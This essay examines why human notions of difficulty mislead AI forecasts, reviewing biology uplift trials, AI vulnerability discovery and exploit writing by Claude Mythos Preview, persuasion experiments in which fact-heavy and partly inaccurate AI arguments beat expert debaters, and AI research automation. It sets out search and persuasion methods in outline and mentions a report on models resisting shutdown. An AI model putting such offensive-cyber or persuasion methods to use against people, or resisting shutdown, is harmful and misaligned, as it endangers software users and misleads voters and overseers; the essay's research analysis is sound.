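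The time people take to learn a skill is also a doubtful guide to what AI will be able to do, because it measures difficulty for humans, as rarity does. Troubleshooting is among the slowest skills for people to learn, but models already outscore virologists on written tests of it. A chatbot can't handle a pipette, which people learn to do in a few weeks.

### The same generation of models, on screen

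Novices gain much more from AI when the work is done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, and most of them did just one task, either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which the Active Site participants also used.

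AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study's headline figure of 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio. The ratio of success rates is about 3.4, and this is the figure comparable to the 1.4 in the laboratory. On the virology test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

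With roughly the same models, novices gained more than twice as much on screen as in the laboratory, though the people and tasks differed and both estimates are imprecise. Even on screen, novices often did worse than the models did alone. On routine molecular biology questions, they scored 25.3% with AI, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring helps when the model is right, but on the DNA assembly task it would have led many people to the wrong materials. In the Active Site trial, people who used AI more heavily did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

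One of the eight sets, a long virology task, showed no gain from AI. Participants scored 53.4% with AI and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, which would have been helping participants find the paper. The result is less reliable because part of the instructions was missing and the models refused some requests, but the explanation is plausible. It may also help to explain the Active Site result, because people with 156 hours and a search engine can find a lot of information themselves. Participants in both groups of that study named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model.

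A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory fits the idea that AI mainly saves time. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, which takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without finished. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without had finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the protein for three people with AI and two without.

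With five people in each group, chance would produce a first-attempt gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are weak evidence of what novices can do alone. The observations are perhaps the most informative results. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model did not have this problem, but Romero-Severson and colleagues report that its long answers slowed people down.

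### Waiting for a repeat

All these results come from models that are more than a year old. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect a new trial could find more uplift. No such trial seems to have appeared by November 2026, when they published their reanalysis. Active Site says it intends to repeat the study. The first one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR's Righetti, who wants such trials run regularly, thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the money.

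Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in a 2026 repeat of the study and 11% in a 2030 one. Half of them put the 2026 figure between 6% and 7.5%, which is close agreement for a forecast based largely on four successes. They also lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

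The panel may have overcorrected. When they answered, nobody had yet shown how many failures began with a wrong choice at the computer, and a new model can eliminate such mistakes much faster than novices can learn to handle cells. If a repeat of the study with current models finds a success rate well above 11%, the panel will have overestimated AI's help in 2025 and underestimated it a year later.

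## Finding software vulnerabilities by searching widely

The novices in the laboratory trial had to carry out the work by hand, however good the advice they received. Finding flaws in software requires no physical work. A model can run a program to test for a possible flaw and then try again, and the model's developer can start a thousand copies of it at once.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working tool that uses it. The most prized vulnerabilities are zero-days, which the software's maintainers do not yet know about. People tend to think that finding one takes a rare talent for seeing what thousands of other readers of the code have missed. A forecaster who believes this will probably expect AI to need the same talent, and so to take a long time to start finding zero-days.

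### A thousand runs on one program

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too good at attacking software to release. Through a scheme called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could fix their own programs first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers used the model to search for flaws. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model in one paragraph to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to check. It then either wrote a report or concluded that it had found nothing.

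The researchers ran many copies of the model in parallel and pointed each at a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw. Beforehand, the model rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the search began with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy read each report and judged whether the flaw was real and important.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and uncovered a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated testing tools had missed.

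Old flaws can survive because they are hard to see or because nobody looks for them. An expert's time is expensive, so experts skip files they assume someone else has checked. An AI run costs under $20 on average, which leaves little reason to skip any file. Flaws therefore go unfound partly because there are too few skilled hackers to check everything, and that shortage is weak evidence of how difficult each flaw is to spot.

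### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a single run finds a particular flaw with probability p, and the runs are independent. The chance that all n runs miss it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one run finds it is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run has a 1% chance of finding a flaw, 300 independent runs have a 95% chance of finding it at least once. At the price per run of the OpenBSD search, they would cost less than $6,000. A security consultant who missed a flaw 99 times out of 100 would seem incompetent, but a model with the same success rate will almost certainly find it if someone pays for enough runs.

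When a single run is very unlikely to find a flaw, a search needs many runs to find it reliably. If each run has a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand runs will find the flaw only 63% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

Assuming that the runs are independent is also optimistic, because copies of one model share its blind spots. Suppose a program has two flaws, one that the model finds in 2% of runs and one that it can never find. The average detection rate is 1%, as before, but 300 runs will almost certainly find the first flaw and will never find the second. Giving each copy a different file adds variety, but the copies will still miss any flaw that the model can't find.

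### Who checks the reports?

A successful run is only useful if someone can tell it apart from the others. Suppose 300 runs produce three correct reports, and one run in five reports a flaw that isn't there, giving about 60 false reports. If software can sort the reports, the false ones add almost no work. If an expert needs a day to check each one, the search takes about 63 days of expert work, and the availability of experts again limits how much can be searched.

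Anthropic's researchers concentrated on errors in how programs use memory, partly because these are easy to check with a standard tool that detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't. In earlier work with Opus 4.6, the team reported 112 flaws to Firefox's developers, all of which proved real. Other flaws let a program do something its designers meant to forbid, such as admitting a user without a password, and may not cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the near-perfect automatic check doesn't work for these flaws.

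Even when a flaw is known to be real, people still have to judge how serious it is, report it and fix it. The table shows how far this work had progressed for the flaws found in Anthropic's search of open-source software. The May figures come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
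|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In five months, reviewers more than tripled the total number of candidates they had reviewed, but the number of unreviewed candidates still grew from about 21,100 to about 31,600. Maintainers had patched fewer than 2% of the candidates by November.

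Nobody knows how many of the unreviewed candidates are real. Reviewers confirmed 94% of those they examined by November, but the software security company Echo, which compiled the May figures, cautions that these were unlikely to be a random sample. If Anthropic sent out its most promising candidates first, a smaller share of the rest will be real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed share includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix.

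### The highlight reel

Shortly after the announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only a "highlight reel" of successes. Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 flaws. Schneier and Lie replied that this left out how often the model raised false alarms before anyone filtered its output. If a model raises thousands of false alarms, skilled people still have to sort through them. They also expected the model to do best on software like its training data, such as browsers and popular open-source projects, and worst on software such as that in medical devices and industrial control systems. In the formula, p may be far lower for a hospital's equipment than for Firefox.

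Later figures support part of the complaint. According to Anthropic, by May reviewers had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found 90.6% of them real, but rated only 69% of the real ones high or critical. Maintainers gave lower ratings still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The first 198 reports therefore made the model look better at judging severity than it was, but did not overstate its ability to find real flaws.

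Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the confirmed share because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and issues a new one. His point that the totals didn't match is stronger. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while the ledger showed 202.

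Results varied widely between projects. A Mythos scan of curl, a data-transfer tool, produced five reports, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability. Firefox developers credited Mythos with finding 271 of the 423 security flaws they fixed in April 2026. A penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by attacking them) discusses both cases in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* and suggests that curl is a hard target because it is small and other AI tools had already scanned it heavily.

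In June, Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that something about the data was "fishy", because maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. The shortage of reviewers explains much of the lack of patches without any deception, but it doesn't explain why the totals disagree. Outsiders still cannot examine most of the candidate flaws.

### Exploit writing needed a better model

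Wide searching only partly explains Mythos Preview's success at finding flaws, because an older model, Opus 4.6, did less well with the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues gave several models one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused around 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595. At the highest level, where an attacker gains full control of what the program does next, Mythos Preview had ten successes and Opus 4.6 had none.

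The gap was much wider on a test of exploit writing, which many security professionals consider the more elite skill. Anthropic took 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code and gave each model five attempts to exploit each flaw. Of each model's 250 attempts, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits (0.8%) and Mythos Preview produced 181 (72%). Both models had the same number of tries, and an exploit either works or doesn't, so neither breadth nor ease of checking can explain the difference.

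More attempts with Opus 4.6 would help an attacker who wants any working exploit much more than one who has to break a particular target. At 0.8% per attempt, the formula gives a 91% chance of at least one working exploit in 300 tries. But the model's two successes came from at most two of the 50 flaws, and five failed attempts at each of the others are too few to tell whether the chance of success is small or zero.

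The Firefox test was easier than a real attack, because every attempt began with a known crash and the researchers had removed the browser's outer defences. Anthropic designed and ran the test itself, and Help Net Security notes that nobody has independently replicated it. However, a separate benchmark, ExploitBench, shows a similar gap between models. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases in the equivalent part of Chrome, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in one or two.

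Models learned to find software flaws before they learned to exploit them, as people who consider exploitation harder would have predicted. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Only a month later, they announced Mythos Preview, which was also good at exploiting them. Anyone who expected the difference in difficulty to give years of warning would have been badly wrong.

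The jump may have happened partly because an exploit needs many steps to succeed in a row, so a modest gain at each step can greatly improve the odds that the whole exploit works. Carlini and colleagues suggest another reason, that exploit writing is mostly a mechanical process of chaining together well-understood techniques. They observe that most human attackers don't invent new techniques either. They also say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If they are right, exploit writing's reputation for difficulty made the capability seem further off than it was. But they offered this explanation after the model had succeeded, when it is easy to call a task mechanical.

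They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke up to a complete, working exploit. Unlike the laboratory novices, these engineers had the model do the practical work as well as supply the knowledge. But this is an anecdote. They don't say how many overnight attempts produced nothing, and software engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

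### Could smaller models have done it?

If search matters more than talent, a cheap model run on much more code might replace an expensive one. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, argues that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. He took two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and showed it to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process), spotted a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one recovered the full reasoning behind the subtler OpenBSD flaw.

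But giving a model only the relevant code removes most of the search. In the forum discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared this to telling a needle from a single straw instead of finding it in a haystack. For the OpenBSD flaw, the prompt also hinted at what to look for. The security company Semgrep ran a fairer test. It gave models including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the right files and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None correctly identified either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw using cheap models and a system that narrows the search automatically, but it did not claim to have done the same for the OpenBSD flaw.

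Models that are only adequate at finding flaws also raise many false alarms. After a reader's suggestion, Fort showed six models both the flawed FreeBSD code and the repaired version, three times each. They reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code and in 12 of the 18 on the repaired code. At that rate, the models would produce over 6,600 false reports and ten true ones for a program with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. The rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, since the repaired function closely resembled the flawed one, but even 5% would mean about 500 false reports. Fort accepts the problem and says it is why the system around the model matters so much. Searching with many such models requires easy, reliable checking, as Anthropic's thousand runs did.

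AISLE's record suggests that its system checks its findings well. Fort reports over 180 externally validated vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, he adds that the system found three more in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so this record cannot show what small models would achieve alone. Fort also concedes that Mythos Preview may be far better than other models at the inventive part of building exploits. AISLE did not have models build exploits to test this.

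Anthropic benefits commercially if people think its model is uniquely powerful, and AISLE benefits if they think the surrounding system matters more. Schneier, who cited AISLE's results in support of his own doubts, apparently advises the company, according to the penetration tester.

Fort gave over 25 models a harmless piece of code that looks dangerous, an exercise he would expect a junior analyst to pass easily. Most of the larger models failed, including every Anthropic model he tried up to Opus 4.5. The small model that had worked out the OpenBSD flaw, which people had overlooked for 27 years, also failed. This is only one exercise, but a forecaster who ranked the two tasks by human difficulty would have got the order wrong for that model.

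The dispute may have little effect on forecasts of when such abilities will become widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, according to a National Cyber Security Centre official quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If so, even an ability that only the largest models have today will soon be available to anyone who can download and run a model.

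### A trend that kept falling behind

There was some public warning of this. In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 37% of the known flaws in 2024 and 77% of the planted ones (54 of 70) in the 2025 final, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*. AISI has tracked the pace of progress more systematically.

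AISI estimates models' time horizons, meaning the length of cyber task they can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI warns that its trend lines are not predictions, but anyone planning defences would have used them that way. The choice of line made a large difference, since task length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second.

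A rough calculation shows that progress was much faster than either rate implied. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. A horizon of eight hours is 30 times as long, or almost five doublings, which would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 at the second. By May 2026, about eight months after that release, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison is approximate because a single model can be above or below the trend.

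Six tasks is also a very small sample, and AISI has timed people on only some of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. But it limits how much text a model can process per task, which understates what the models can do. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, so AISI can no longer say how fast the horizon is growing.

AISI's next forecast was more clearly wrong. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in all 23 runs they completed between them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Romanian news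 site CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout the year and still underestimated progress.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a real one. It had no human defenders, and the models ran with their safeguards off. Help Net Security reports that a configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

The formula for repeated attempts is of little use here, because a model that succeeds in every run doesn't need hundreds of them. Each run still involved plenty of trial and error. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours and cost $168, and in that time the model formed hypotheses, tested them and built its own tools. This looks more like the patient work of a skilled researcher than a long series of quick guesses.

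AISI's errors don't fit the prestige explanation well. Its staff measured the models directly and repeatedly, so they had much less need than most forecasters to picture a gifted hacker, yet they still expected the capabilities to arrive later than they did. Underestimating the general pace of AI progress could by itself explain that. A better test would be a forecast, made before 2026, of when AI would find unknown flaws in heavily checked software. The closest is a 2025 survey question about Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles with known solutions, but solving those takes a different skill.

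## Persuading people in conversation

AISI repeatedly underestimated how fast AI's cyber abilities would improve, but the best-known prediction about persuasion was that AI would become good at it early. In an October 2023 post, reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*, OpenAI head Sam Altman wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He gave no date and didn't define superhuman, so nobody can score the prediction exactly. That December, OpenAI made persuasion one of four categories of risk it tracked, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting autonomously.

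Judging by what humans find difficult suggests that AI would learn to persuade people late. People often picture a great persuader as someone charming who reads the other person and finds the one argument that will work, and a chatbot that sees only text seems unlikely to manage that. However, published forecasts that AI would learn persuasion late are hard to find, and the persuasion question in a 2025 survey of several risk areas is still unresolved. The clearer mistake was about how AI would persuade people.

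### Facts worked better than personal details

Many people feared that AI would tailor its arguments to each individual. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other techniques on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after chatting for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, which argued for the position. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The table shows how many points each change added to a model's effect.

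| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion | 2.32 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Personal information helped least. The researchers tried three ways of using it, from telling the model the participant's opinion and reasons to training it on data such as age, gender and party, and none added more than one point.

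The fourth row describes a technique that outsiders could copy. The researchers trained a model to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind, then had it pick the best of at least 12. The 2.32 points are an average for open models. For one small model, the technique raised the effect from about six points to nine, which matched that of a much larger model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4o in the last row was about the same size as that version but had different post-training, the training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

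The researchers also compared eight instructions for the models. The two closest to the popular picture of persuasion were moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experience. Both made models less persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as they could. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which made models 27% more persuasive than the simple instruction did.

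Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an extra 0.3 points of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

The most persuasive models were also less accurate. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62% when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. Telling one model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

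In July 2025, the team concluded that AI could overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. They based this prediction on something machines do well, without considering how rare the skill is among people.

### Champions and fundraisers

That October, a team with several of the same members began testing the prediction. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In three of the experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on UK policy.

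The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. A later experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

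| Persuader | Change in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI models | about 13 |

AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 6.1. In the first two experiments, the researchers also estimated each person's effect separately, and no one's effect was larger than the AI average.

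Elite debaters moved opinion only 3.6 points more than ordinary online workers did, a smaller gap than AI's lead over the debaters. If forecasters judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best people exceed everyone else, as Erdil argues, persuasion would look harder to them from debaters' competition wins than from these scores. Debaters win competitions by convincing judges, which may be a somewhat different skill from changing a stranger's opinion. As with the virologists, the result is surprising partly because the experts did less well than their standing would suggest.

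In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3p and the canvassers increased it by 6.6p.

The first version of the paper described AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and the figures above give a ratio of 3.2. Both compare gains over the control group, not total donations. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5p to 11.6p. The difference between AI and the canvassers, 14.7p, is more certain, with an interval of 11.3p to 18.1p.

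### More claims in less time

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words. The AI models averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models wait about 92 seconds and write messages of roughly the debaters' length.

For eight hours, 43 of the debaters also used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect on opinion rose by only one point, which could be chance. At full speed, the AI still beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points, but the slowed version tied with them.

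Slowing the AI reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell about half as much. When the researchers compared people and full-speed AI at the same number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness.

These results support the simple explanation that AI leads because it can make many relevant claims very quickly. But the experiment changed the AI's speed and message length, and the number of claims changed as a result. Nobody has shown that the claims themselves persuade people. Several explanations would fit the data. More claims might give each listener a better chance of hearing the one that matters to them, or people might take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

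Accuracy seems to have mattered little to participants. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

The evidence that persuasion doesn't depend on charm is less complete. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. However, participants in the donation experiment rated the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. They may have rated it highly on everything because it had convinced them, but the ratings are not evidence that the AI persuaded people despite being cold.

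The number of claims may also explain changes in donations less well than changes in opinions. The researchers note that in earlier work, conversations full of information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the donation experiment, they told the AI to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers by the largest margin on helping them form a plan to give.

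A forecaster who expected a persuasive AI to be good at reading people might therefore have watched for the wrong signs of progress, such as models that build detailed profiles of their users. The same expectation could lead people to choose the wrong defences. Keeping personal data away from political chatbots would have reduced their effect by less than half a point in the 2025 experiments, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

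### Attention, time and opponents

The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation about policy lasted 14 minutes. A real campaign has to get people to start such a conversation and stay in it without pay. If one voter in a hundred does, and the AI moves each of them by 13 points, average opinion among all voters shifts by 0.13 points. An advertisement that reaches half the voters and moves each of them by one point shifts average opinion by 0.5 points, nearly four times as much. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than its persuasiveness.

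Most of the effect also faded. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the 2025 study retained between 36% and 42% of the change. In the later experiments, researchers asked about the same policy issues again after five to ten months and received 2,782 responses. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. People can talk to a chatbot every day, though, and these experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

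In these experiments, each participant heard an AI argue only one side of the issue. In an election, opposing campaigns could use similar models on the same voters. The effects might largely cancel out, or the campaign with the better model might keep an advantage. The companies that supply the models could also affect the outcome by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

The format probably favoured AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. With prepared answers, they could have sent far more information, which could have narrowed the gap, since speed seems to be AI's main advantage. The canvassers also could not use their voices or faces. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, but they did not test spoken conversation. Friends and doctors, whom people already trust,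 might also do better than the strangers in these experiments.

### Two developers disagree about the risk

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion before most of this evidence existed. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it fails. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

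The experiments are strong evidence that persuasion can be measured, at least in text chats. The effects fade, which gives some support to the view that the harm can be remedied, but voters who change their minds back after an election can't change their votes.

Outside observers disagreed about the decision. Fortune (2025) quoted one critic who called it a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. It also quoted a safety researcher who thought it reasonable because manipulation is hard to test before release and vaguer than helping someone build a weapon. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion on its list of risks for further research. Altman still seemed concerned in an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. According to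 its summary, accidental persuasion by AI worries him more than a deliberate takeover.

Google DeepMind (2025) moved in the opposite direction on 22 September 2025, when it announced a new capability threshold for harmful manipulation, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) confirmed the same day. The company added the threshold because people could misuse a highly manipulative model to cause large-scale harm. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to add to severe harm. The company gives no number for "substantially", so it is unclear whether a 13-point shift on a policy question would count.

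Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and accepts some of the arguments for treating persuasion differently. It advises against very costly measures to protect such a model from theft, because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. But it still tests for the ability, and in March 2026 it described experiments that measure how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries to (Google DeepMind, 2026).

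The two companies are closer than their main safety policies suggest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law, lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, as a systemic risk. The framework sets levels of ability for cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for manipulation, where OpenAI prefers monitoring models after release to testing them beforehand. The two companies still disagree about whether a model's score on a persuasion test should be able to delay its release.

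## Automating AI research: having ideas and running experiments

An AI system that could do AI research might make all the other dangerous capabilities arrive sooner, including those in biology and hacking. Experts disagree about whether the automation of AI research has started. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, describes two camps. Some observers see AI's growing role in research as evidence that full automation is on the way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

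Among researchers, having ideas carries more prestige than engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how careers at the company progress. New employees carry out tasks that someone else has specified, more experienced employees receive a goal and design their own approach, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. People who judge difficulty by human standards would expect AI to acquire these skills in the same order.

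### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast of which parts of AI research will be automated first comes from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might improve itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide AI research into two kinds of work. Experiment selection means thinking up experiments, deciding which to run and interpreting the results. Experiment implementation means coding, running and monitoring them. They expect AI to match the best human coders at implementation first. If that happens in March 2027, their median date for an AI that matches the best human researchers at everything is July 2027. The gap is short because the AI coders would speed up the remaining work. If only humans did that work, with no extra computing power, it would probably take about four years.

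They expect AI to become superhuman at coding before research because it can learn from a great deal of existing code, and a computer can check whether new code passes its tests. Research comes later in their forecast because it is much harder to check whether a piece of research contributes to its field, not because research is more prestigious. They also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, citing Moravec's paradox and how bad people generally are at guessing which skills will be harder.

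AI 2027's forecasters expected research taste, the ability to pick experiments that pay off, to come last, but they disagreed about how far it would lag behind other skills. The project's *Timelines Forecast* notes that two of them expected the first superhuman coder to have at least as much taste as the median researcher at a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps the same order but forecasts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model did.

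A different view is that ideas are easy to come up with but hard to test. According to Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, AI researchers can tell good ideas from bad ones only by trying them. Each trial takes engineering work, computing power to train a model, and more work to evaluate the result. Even researchers with excellent taste often pick experiments that fail. If this is right, an AI that proposes clever experiments will add little until someone can run them.

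### AI ideas before and after testing

Early evidence suggested that AI could already compete with researchers at having ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a Stanford team recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Some of them wrote research ideas, and reviewers who didn't know which ideas came from AI rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible than the human ones.

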